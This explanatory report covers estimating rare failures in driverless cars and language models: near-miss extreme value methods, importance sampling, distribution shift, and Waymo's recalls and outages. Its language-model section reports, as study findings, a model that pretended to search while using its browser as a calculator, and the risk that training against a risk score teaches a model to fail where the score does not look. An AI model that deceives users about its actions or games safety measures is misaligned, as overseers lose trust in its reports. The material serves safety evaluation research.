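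Estimating ξ precisely takes many near misses, because its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n for n near misses. With 100 near misses and a true ξ of zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. Even with σ fixed, that range corresponds to anywhere from 0 to 31 crashes per 1,000 near misses. About 1,500 near misses would narrow the interval to between −0.05 and 0.05, or 3 to 12 crashes per 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the same curve continues all the way to a crash, which near misses alone cannot confirm.

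There is good evidence that some driving data have heavy tails. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how far vehicles' acceleration departed from what a model expected. A normal distribution underestimated the share of departures beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average. The formula they propose is equivalent to a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive ξ. The value of ξ is 0.23 for the Waymo data they used, but ranges from 0.04 to 0.81 across nine automated-driving datasets. These values describe acceleration, so they cannot simply replace an estimate of ξ for time to collision.

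### Checking near-miss predictions against real crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko introduced this way of predicting crashes in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006). They studied collisions between vehicles on crossing paths at 12 intersections with traffic lights. They measured severity by post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. They divided the observations into short periods and analyzed the closest encounters in each one, rather than using a threshold.

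Measuring the gaps was laborious because people had to go through the video frame by frame. In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, a longer account of the research, Songchitruksa and Tarko explain that neither of the two automatic systems they tested was accurate enough.

After eight hours of observation per site, the predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals from police crash records at seven of the 12 intersections. Perfect predictions would do so at about 11. The short observation period caused part of the shortfall by making the predictions very imprecise. In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as those from four years of crash records.

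Computer vision has since made it practical to analyze much more video. *Opposing-through crash risk forecasting using artificial intelligence-based video analytics for real-time application* (2025) used 97 hours of footage to study crashes between vehicles going straight and oncoming vehicles at intersections. The average prediction was within the 95% confidence limits of the observed crashes. By contrast, *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes an earlier study of freeway lane changes in which the predictions had relatively high errors.

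Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the method at five intersections in Leeds, England. They generated near misses with a traffic model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real driving, then compared the predictions with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. They simulated an hour of morning traffic five times at each intersection. The reported crash frequency fell within the 95% interval at all five intersections when they made a prediction from each run and averaged the five, but at only three when they pooled the near misses before fitting the distribution.

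The intervals are so wide that falling within them is a weak test of a prediction. One intersection had three crashes in three years, so any prediction between 0.21 and 2.92 crashes per year would count as correct. At another, the pooled prediction of 0.04 crashes per year was about an eighth of the actual figure, 0.33, but still fell inside the interval.

In one of the failures, a negative ξ led the method to predict that crashes could not happen at an intersection where police had recorded two in three years. The pooled data from the intersection had a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a σ of 0.42 and a ξ of −0.33. These values put the limit of the distribution about 1.3 seconds beyond the threshold, so it ended before reaching a crash. Liu and colleagues also scaled the results up as if every hour of the year were like the morning rush, which could make a prediction too high.

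Some methods also need adjusting for each location. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) compares predicted pedestrian crashes with observed ones and advises researchers elsewhere to recalibrate one of its settings for local conditions. If they need crash records to do this, they lose much of the benefit of predicting crashes from near misses, and those records may not exist for a new driverless system.

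These studies predict crashes, most of which are not fatal. Predicting deaths would also require a measure of how hard the vehicles would collide and who would be exposed. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), a Virginia Tech study that rated 2,000 near-crashes by severity, found them useful for modeling moderate- and high-severity events but left the most extreme crashes to future research.

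The studies also mostly concern human drivers, and near misses may relate to crashes differently for software. A driverless car that reliably brakes half a second later than most people would have more near misses, as measured by time to collision, but possibly no more crashes. Another car might keep a generous distance from everything it detects but hit the few objects it fails to detect at full speed, so its near misses would be little help in predicting its crashes.

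Sensors on driverless cars can at least supply the measurements. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes how Anis and colleagues used such data to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A convincing test would be to publish a driverless fleet's predicted crash rate and then compare it with the crashes that follow.

### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

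Developers of language models face a similar problem, since they may test a model on a few thousand prompts before it receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) adapted extreme value theory to this case. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once might produce a harmful one on another try. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. Like time to collision, p shows how close a prompt came to causing a failure even if no failure occurred.

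They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores in the test set. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the method assumes that the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at the high end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is the same as setting ξ to zero for the scores. Fitting a and b to the ten points and extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

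For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. The logarithm of this probability shrinks in magnitude by a third between these points. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is then 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

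Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used an AI model to write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. Their baseline assumed that all the prompts' scores followed a normal distribution. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

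| Forecast | Straight-line method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but a minority of very poor forecasts seems to have raised the average. Overall, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, and this rose to 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The method was too optimistic 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An optimistic forecast could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

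For most of these tests, they measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful text, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error in the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But this test used just 10,000 prompts per substance and excluded substances for which the first 100 prompts had already shown a high risk.

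The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because checking them on billions would have cost too much. The test prompts and the later ones also came from the same source. Real users' prompts differ from test prompts, and people trying to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

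They divide the error into parts. One part is random variation in the highest test scores, which usually makes forecasts slightly too high. Another is curvature, since the high end of the distribution may not follow a straight line. The forecast can also be far too low if later use includes a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is like this, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while 10 billion prompts in use will contain about 100. Calculations based on the other prompts cannot reliably predict how the model will respond to these.

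Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the forecast becomes accurate. A version of this training that changed the model as little as possible reduced the forecast's squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They caution that a model trained to lower its risk score may learn to fail in ways the score does not measure, for example by producing the harmful text later in its answer.

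Other researchers try to observe the rare behavior instead of extrapolating to it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a version of a model altered to be less safe to estimate probabilities of harmful answers of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) work toward severe behavior in stages. They find the prompts that produce the worst answers, search for similar prompts that produce even worse ones, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. If a tenth of the prompts at each of four stages pass, the final behavior has a probability of one in 10,000.

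Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models for excessively long answers and ten of those for repetitive answers as well. They generated the prompts with a mathematical formula rather than collecting them from users, and the probabilities changed when they used a different formula. They therefore describe the results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see such answers.

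In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well a developer can predict a model's behavior in actual use. They took real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next answer. They used the share of bad answers as the forecast and checked it against real conversations after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The researchers predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but it did so in 35.2.

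Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their test setup and the released product. It did not come from extrapolating to rare events, because that behavior was common enough to count directly. For rarer failures, the number of conversations sampled becomes the limit. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

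## Using simulation to make rare failures frequent

Developers can simulate far more driving or conversation than they could observe in real use, but a rare failure is still rare in a realistic simulation. Estimating its rate with a standard error of 10% of its value still takes about 100 failures. If the failure happens once in a million runs, that means about 100 million runs, which must be repeated for every new version of the software.

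Importance sampling avoids most of this cost. Developers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weight the results to correct for it.

### How the weights work

Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the riskier simulation. Let I(x) be 1 if the system crashes in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is then

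p = Σ P(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) [P(x)/q(x)] I(x)

The second sum is the average result of the riskier simulation if each crash counts as P(x)/q(x) crashes instead of one.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 100,000, and the system crashes in 10% of those cases, so the true rate of these crashes is one per million trips. A developer simulates 2,000 trips and puts a sharp cut-in in half of them, which leads to about 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by their simulated frequency, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is therefore 100 × 0.00002/2,000, or one in a million. The standard error is just under 10% of the estimate, about the same as from 100 million simulated trips with cut-ins at their real frequency.

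*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argued for estimating a probability this way instead of trying to prove that a car always drives correctly. Correct driving is hard to define, since a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck.

### When the riskier traffic leaves something out

The weighted estimate is right on average only if q(x) is above zero for every situation that could end in a crash. Suppose the system also fails to recognize overturned trucks. It meets one on two trips in a million and always hits it, so its true crash rate is three per million. If the simulator contains no overturned trucks, the estimate is still one per million, with a standard error of 10%. The standard error measures only the variation between simulated runs, so it doesn't reflect crashes with trucks that never appear in them.

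Adding trucks at their real frequency meets the mathematical condition but hardly helps. The 1,000 runs without a cut-in would have only a 0.2% chance of including a truck. In about 998 of every 1,000 such studies, the estimate would still be about one per million. In the other two, a single truck crash with a weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to about one per thousand. The average over all 1,000 studies would be correct, but a developer normally runs only one study.

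Long, busy scenes also let a few runs dominate the result, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose the weight at each step averages 1 and has a variance of only 0.1. Over 100 independent steps, or ten seconds of driving at ten steps per second, the average squared weight reaches 1.1^100, or about 13,800. The effective number of runs can fall by about that factor. In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng explained that this is why most earlier tests of this kind used short scenes with few vehicles.

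### Training traffic to be dangerous

Liu and Feng (2024) describe a related problem in machine learning in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Dangerous moments are so rare in driving data that a neural network has little to learn from, and safer systems produce even fewer of them. Liu and Feng show that if only one training example in a million carries useful information, the variance of the training signal can be at least a million times as large when the network learns from all the data as when it learns from the useful examples alone. The proof assumes that the size of the signal does not depend on whether an example is useful, which is most plausible early in training.

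Feng and Liu had already used this idea to test driverless cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the cars around the one they were testing. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from rewards, and this one was rewarded for making the crash estimate more precise. The researchers also removed moments without danger from its training data, which cut 99.3% of time steps in a preliminary experiment. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

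Most cars in the simulation behaved normally so that the weights would stay manageable. At selected moments, the network changed the probability that the most threatening car would make a dangerous move. The table shows how many runs were needed for a 90% confidence interval extending 30% to either side of the estimate.

| Test | Runs with normal traffic | Runs with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
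| Simulated highway, 400 meters | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, 25 kilometers | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-meter highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in normal traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold because the weights were unequal. It took about 290 crashes in the trained traffic to reach the precision that 30 crashes would give in normal traffic.

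In the track tests, a real Lincoln MKZ ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, while a computer added virtual traffic around it. This tested real steering and braking without putting anyone in danger. But a failure that the virtual traffic rarely provoked could easily never occur in 117 runs.

Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million simulated runs in normal traffic, and the weighted crash rates matched. Training the traffic a different way produced crash rates that were too low. The researchers detected this error by comparing those rates with the normal-traffic result, which a developer using importance sampling to avoid those runs would not have.

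The simulated conditions covered road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, but not weather, for example. The speed-up therefore applies to estimating crashes in that simulated world.

### A proposed independent safety test

The Michigan group has since developed the method into a proposed test for outside examiners to use. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, and two longer papers followed in October 2026.

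In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make simulated drivers cause crashes by giving each driver a small chance of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust how often different errors occur until the mix of crashes resembles real crash records.

To make this traffic riskier, the program looks for moves that are both plausible and likely to cause a crash. It estimates the chance of a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the system being tested. The same test can therefore be used on any system, but it may include too few of the moves that people handle easily and software does not. Choosing some moves at random reduces this problem.

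*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer version of Autoware. About 3,500 simulated laps of the university's test track gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The system passed only six of 14 tests of basic skills. It hit pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk in 79% of cases.

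This is strong evidence that Autoware was unsafe in the simulation but a weak test of importance sampling, because at that crash rate plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a system as safe as people, it would take about 33 million miles to produce as many, and importance sampling would have to find much rarer failures.

The new crash rate is also at least hundreds of times higher than the earlier one, even allowing for the length of a run. The 21 million runs in the 2023 calculation imply about 1.4 Autoware crashes per million runs on the same urban track. The software, route and simulated traffic had all changed, so the published figures do not show how much of the difference comes from Autoware's driving.

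Finding some of the failures was useful regardless of their exact frequency. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck after replanning its path around a car that was entering. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the fault and the developers fixed it.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

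Waymo concentrated on severe events in another way, by starting with fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, identified 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They simulated the 72 that had enough information and fit the study, which excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. They replaced the driver who started the dangerous situation (the initiator), the one who had to react to it (the responder), or each in turn with Waymo's system.

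| Role of Waymo's system | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe crash | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the initiator's role, the system avoided every crash through ordinary good driving, such as stopping at red lights and staying in its lane. In the responder's role, it avoided 20 crashes without hard braking or swerving and 12 with an emergency maneuver. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the system's vehicle from behind. The researchers ran each simulation five times and used the worst result.

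If the 39 responder cases were a random sample of similar crashes, the 95% interval for the share avoided would be 66% to 92%. This interval leaves out uncertainty about the vehicles' original speeds and positions, because the researchers used a single reconstruction of each crash.

The 82% is not a comparison with typical human drivers either, because the researchers selected only crashes that had happened, so the drivers in the sample had avoided none of them. Other people may have avoided crashing in similar situations, leaving no police record.

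*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) later made a fairer comparison using NIEON, Waymo's model of a sober driver who is already watching the danger. The study examined 16 conflicts, apparently the 12 that required an emergency maneuver and the four that ended in a milder crash. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. An attentive person would therefore have prevented most of the harm too, although Waymo's system left less than half as much risk (7% compared with 16%).

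This comparison covers only the emergency response. According to Waymo's page on the study, NIEON starts with the speed and position Waymo's system had before the conflict. It therefore benefits from any cautious driving that Waymo's system did beforehand.

Replaying human crashes cannot reveal crashes that only the AI would cause, because the sample contains only situations in which people failed. An AI system may also fail in situations that people handle without noticing any danger. Suppose people have 100 fatal crashes over a certain distance, and a system would avoid 90 of them but cause 91 new ones. The replay would show a 90% reduction in fatal crashes, even though the system would have 101 over the same distance.

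Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the Chandler crashes may not represent those an automated system would have, and that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of the system's safety. Waymo's record on public roads is better evidence of overall safety because it reflects both the crashes the system avoids and new kinds of crashes.

### How simulator error enters the estimate

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the riskier traffic and the simulator's normal traffic, but not for any difference between the simulator's normal traffic and real traffic. If sharp cut-ins happen on one real trip in 50,000, twice as often as the developer assumed, every weight in the cut-in example should be twice as large. The true crash rate is then two per million, even if the simulation gives a very precise estimate of one per million.

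When the two sources of error are independent, the total relative error is roughly

√(sampling error² + simulator error²)

With a sampling error of 10% and a simulator error of 50%, the total error is 51%. Running 100 times as many simulations cuts the sampling error to 1% but lowers the total only to 50%.

Simulating human drivers in the same traffic as the AI can cancel some of the simulator's error. If cut-ins are half as common in the simulator as on real roads, and they cause all the crashes of both people and the AI, both crash rates will be half their true values and the ratio between them will be correct. But an error that affects only the AI remains in the ratio.

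The Michigan test may have had this kind of error because the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of making it detect them with its sensors. The simulation therefore could not produce crashes caused by failing to detect a pedestrian. Liu, Wang and colleagues name the realism of simulated sensor data and of human behavior as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and the road.

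The simulator's human crash rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. But the simulated drivers' errors were tuned using crash data, so some of this agreement came from the tuning. The comparison also doesn't show whether the simulator predicts how people behave around a driverless car, which may brake or hesitate in unfamiliar ways.

As with near-miss methods, comparing a simulation's predictions with later crashes is a more convincing test, but for fatal crashes this requires enough real fatal crashes. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing road testing and found that all had substantial gaps or weaknesses and that none could fully replace road testing. Simulation can still contribute to a wider safety case.

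### Rare outputs of language models

Testing language models avoids some of these problems because developers can run the real model instead of a simulated one, but they still need to know which inputs it will receive. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton set up a test in which they chose the inputs and could measure the true probability of a rare output.

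The experiments used small models and eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top choice for what comes next. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The values treated as true came from running 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. A one-in-a-billion token would be the top choice only about four times in that many inputs, so the values for the rarest tokens have a standard error of almost 50%.

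Wu and Hilton developed two importance sampling methods that search for inputs likely to produce the token, then weight each one by how common it is. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes from each input) into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 real inputs provide a million artificial combinations.

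Importance sampling did better than QLD in this study. Across two small models, its average error scores ranged from 2.2 to 3.3, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for QLD and 6.5 and 6.9 for a constant guess. However, these scores overstate the methods' accuracy. As Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the scoring rule gave an infinite penalty to any estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using known true probabilities, which a developer would not have for a real model.

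Parulekar and Liu tested the methods without that adjustment on models with one, two and four layers. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and so gave an estimate of zero, which is the overturned-truck problem again. QLD avoided zeros, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens, probably because it treats the two parts of the activations as independent.

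Their own method works toward the rare output in stages, like that of Eshra and colleagues, but it searches activations instead of prompts. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more. Some were far too low because the method samples activations from a fitted distribution that did not match the model's real activations, which is a form of simulator error.

The best method depended on how the score weighted overestimates and underestimates. When it weighted them about equally, the staged method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better because it usually overestimated. A developer checking for catastrophic behavior might therefore prefer QLD and accept more false alarms.

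These experiments concern single tokens, but a harmful answer usually contains many. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to whole answers. It uses a less safe version of the model to generate harmful answers more often, then weights them by their probability under the original model. That gives the risk for a particular prompt. Estimating the risk across all users would also require knowing how often they send each kind of prompt.

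Researchers are also trying to calculate the probability of rare events without sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe a method from 2026 that tracks how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer of a network. The method can outperform random sampling, including on some rare events, but so far it applies to simple networks with random weights rather than to trained language models.

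## When past performance no longer applies

Road records, like simulations, do not give reliable information about situations they leave out. A measured event rate is an average over the places, weather, software and traffic in which a system ran, so even an accurate rate can be wrong for a different mix of conditions. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a change between the conditions in which a system was measured and those in which people use it.

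### The overall rate as a weighted average

Suppose analysts divide a system's use into conditions, such as dry streets, snow and freeways. Let w_s be the share of exposure in condition s, and λ_s the event rate there. The overall event rate is

λ = Σ w_s λ_s

A distribution shift can change the shares, the rates or both.

Suppose people crash at the same rate in every condition, and set that rate to 1. A system that is 80% safer than people in 99% of its driving and 100 times worse in the remaining 1% has an overall crash rate of 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.2. It is about 20% worse than people overall, and 83% of its crashes happen in that 1% of its driving.

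If the test record lacks that 1%, the estimate settles at 0.2, and more testing in familiar conditions only narrows the interval around it. After 10,000 crashes, the 95% interval would run from 0.196 to 0.204, though the true rate would be six times as high. If the record included the unusual conditions at their real frequency, the problem would show up quickly. At a human rate of one crash per million miles, the system would average one crash per 10,000 miles of unusual driving, which it would cover in its first million miles overall.

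A system that is much safer than people in most conditions can do far worse than them in unusual ones and still be safer overall. In this example, the system would have to be about 80 times as dangerous as human drivers in the unusual 1% to cancel the benefit. If it were only 20% safer than people elsewhere, being 21 times as dangerous would be enough.

Changing only the share of miles driven in each city can also alter a comparison substantially. The Bay Area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because its human baseline is so high. Without the Bay Area, the fleet's injury crash rate stays at 0.67 per million miles, but the human baseline drops from 3.77 to 2.49 and the reduction drops from 82% to 73%. If Waymo expanded mainly into places like Phoenix and Los Angeles, its overall reduction would shrink even if its cars drove as well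 as before in every city.

Four kinds of change can make an old average a poor guide.

| Change | What happens to the average | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New places or conditions | The shares change, and some conditions have no data | A first winter with snow |
| New software or hardware | The system's rates change | An update that alters how a car yields |
| Different behavior by other people | The rates change with no update | Pedestrians who expect robotaxis to stop |
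| Growth in scale | Failures happen together | A fault in every copy of the software |

### Freeways, snow and the first miles in Austin

Waymo's comparison leaves out snow as well as freeways. The cities it covers have no appreciable snowfall, so neither Waymo's data nor the human baseline includes snowy driving. To make the comparison in a city with snowy winters, Waymo would need a new human baseline as well as new miles driven by its own cars.

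On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars over the same problem earlier in the year (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

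*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) discusses the freeway ban alongside the company's crash figures. Those figures come from other roads, so they don't conflict with the ban. The ban also doesn't show that Waymo crashes more than people on freeways, since nobody has published its crash rate there.

A hazard can justify stopping a service even if the service is still safer than human drivers overall. If construction zones made up 0.2% of a fleet's miles, the fleet's crash rate there would have to be about 400 times the human rate to cancel an 82% reduction elsewhere. Someone who cares only about total crashes might therefore let the service continue, but a regulator may reasonably object that the company can fix the danger and that road workers bear most of it.

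Performance in other cities did carry over to Austin. The IIHS study's result there was based on only two crashes, and an exact interval for the ratio to the human rate runs from 0.13 to 3.7. By June 2026, the fleet had driven 21 million miles in the city and had about 11 injury crashes, compared with 68 expected, a reduction of 84%. The average from other cities had predicted this much better than the first local data. In Atlanta, the reduction was 87%. Teoh and colleagues still warn that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies.

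### School buses and the December 2025 recall

Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release dated August 20, 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

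Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and Waymo recorded the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December, after also looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, it decided to file a recall.

The violations continued. In a letter that November, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 per week. Five came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place, although some of the cars did not yet have the fix. The total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

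Those numbers are too small to show whether the update helped. At the old rate, the district would have had seven or eight more violations in the roughly five school weeks between the letter and mid-January, and it recorded five. Even if the update had done nothing, a count of five or fewer would occur about a quarter of the time.

At least one later case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus on January 12 and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. The software had stopped the car correctly, so a test of the software alone might not have caught this failure.

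In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

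Passing stopped school buses did not affect Waymo's crash rates, because no car hit a child while doing so. A system can have a low crash rate despite dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. To compare this behavior with human driving, researchers would need to know how many times Waymo's cars and human drivers met a stopped school bus, and neither figure is public.

### Many software versions in one estimate

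Waymo says it pools data from different software releases partly to gain statistical power. It also argues that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown so fast, and that researchers pool data from several manufacturers when they study emergency braking systems. Waymo approves each new release through a separate internal process.

The pooled rate measures how the service has performed so far, but it is a weak check on the newest release. If an update doubled the injury crash rate during a tenth of the fleet's miles, the pooled rate would rise by 10%, and the reported reduction would fall from 82% to 80%.

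The table shows how many miles the fleet would have to drive on a new release to have 80% power to detect that the release is worse than earlier ones. The calculation uses a one-sided 5% test, treats Waymo's average rates so far as the known rates of earlier releases, and assumes the fleet drives 4 million miles per week.

| Change in the new release | Miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes double | 14 million | 3 to 4 weeks |
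| Injury crashes rise by 20% | 240 million | 14 months |
| Serious crashes double | 820 million | 4 years |
| Serious crashes rise by 20% | 15 billion | 72 years |

A company can therefore notice a large change in injury crashes while a release is still in use, but crashes alone will almost never show whether one release was deadlier than another.

Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes has held steady since 170 million miles, so the newest 100 million miles cannot have been much worse than the earlier ones. That steady estimate rules out a large and lasting decline in average performance, but not a short-lived fault or one confined to a rare situation.

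### When other people adapt

An AI system's event rate can change even if nobody updates the system. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to argue that people will cross more freely in front of cars they expect to stop. Drivers might also cut in front of robotaxis more often once they learn how the cars respond.

If bolder pedestrians doubled Waymo's rate of pedestrian injury crashes, its reduction in those crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 93% to 85%. A system with a 20% advantage would lose all of it if such behavior raised its crash rate by a quarter.

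### A blackout in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many requests came in at once that the remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections and blocked traffic.

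Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these had ordinary causes, such as congestion. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service an hour later. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

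The city's account is more critical. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve Waymo's cars at least 63 times, and that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably the number of stops, not cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

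The confirmation system had worked in smaller outages, and a simple model shows why that was poor evidence about a large one. Suppose 800 cars each need one minute of help after every hour of driving, and 25 remote workers are on duty. On average 13 workers are busy, and the cars need more than 25 only about 0.1% of the time. If an outage makes 50 of the cars need help after every ten minutes of driving, about 17 workers are busy and no car waits long. If it affects all 800 cars, they need about 73 workers, and with only 25 each request takes an average of 22 minutes.

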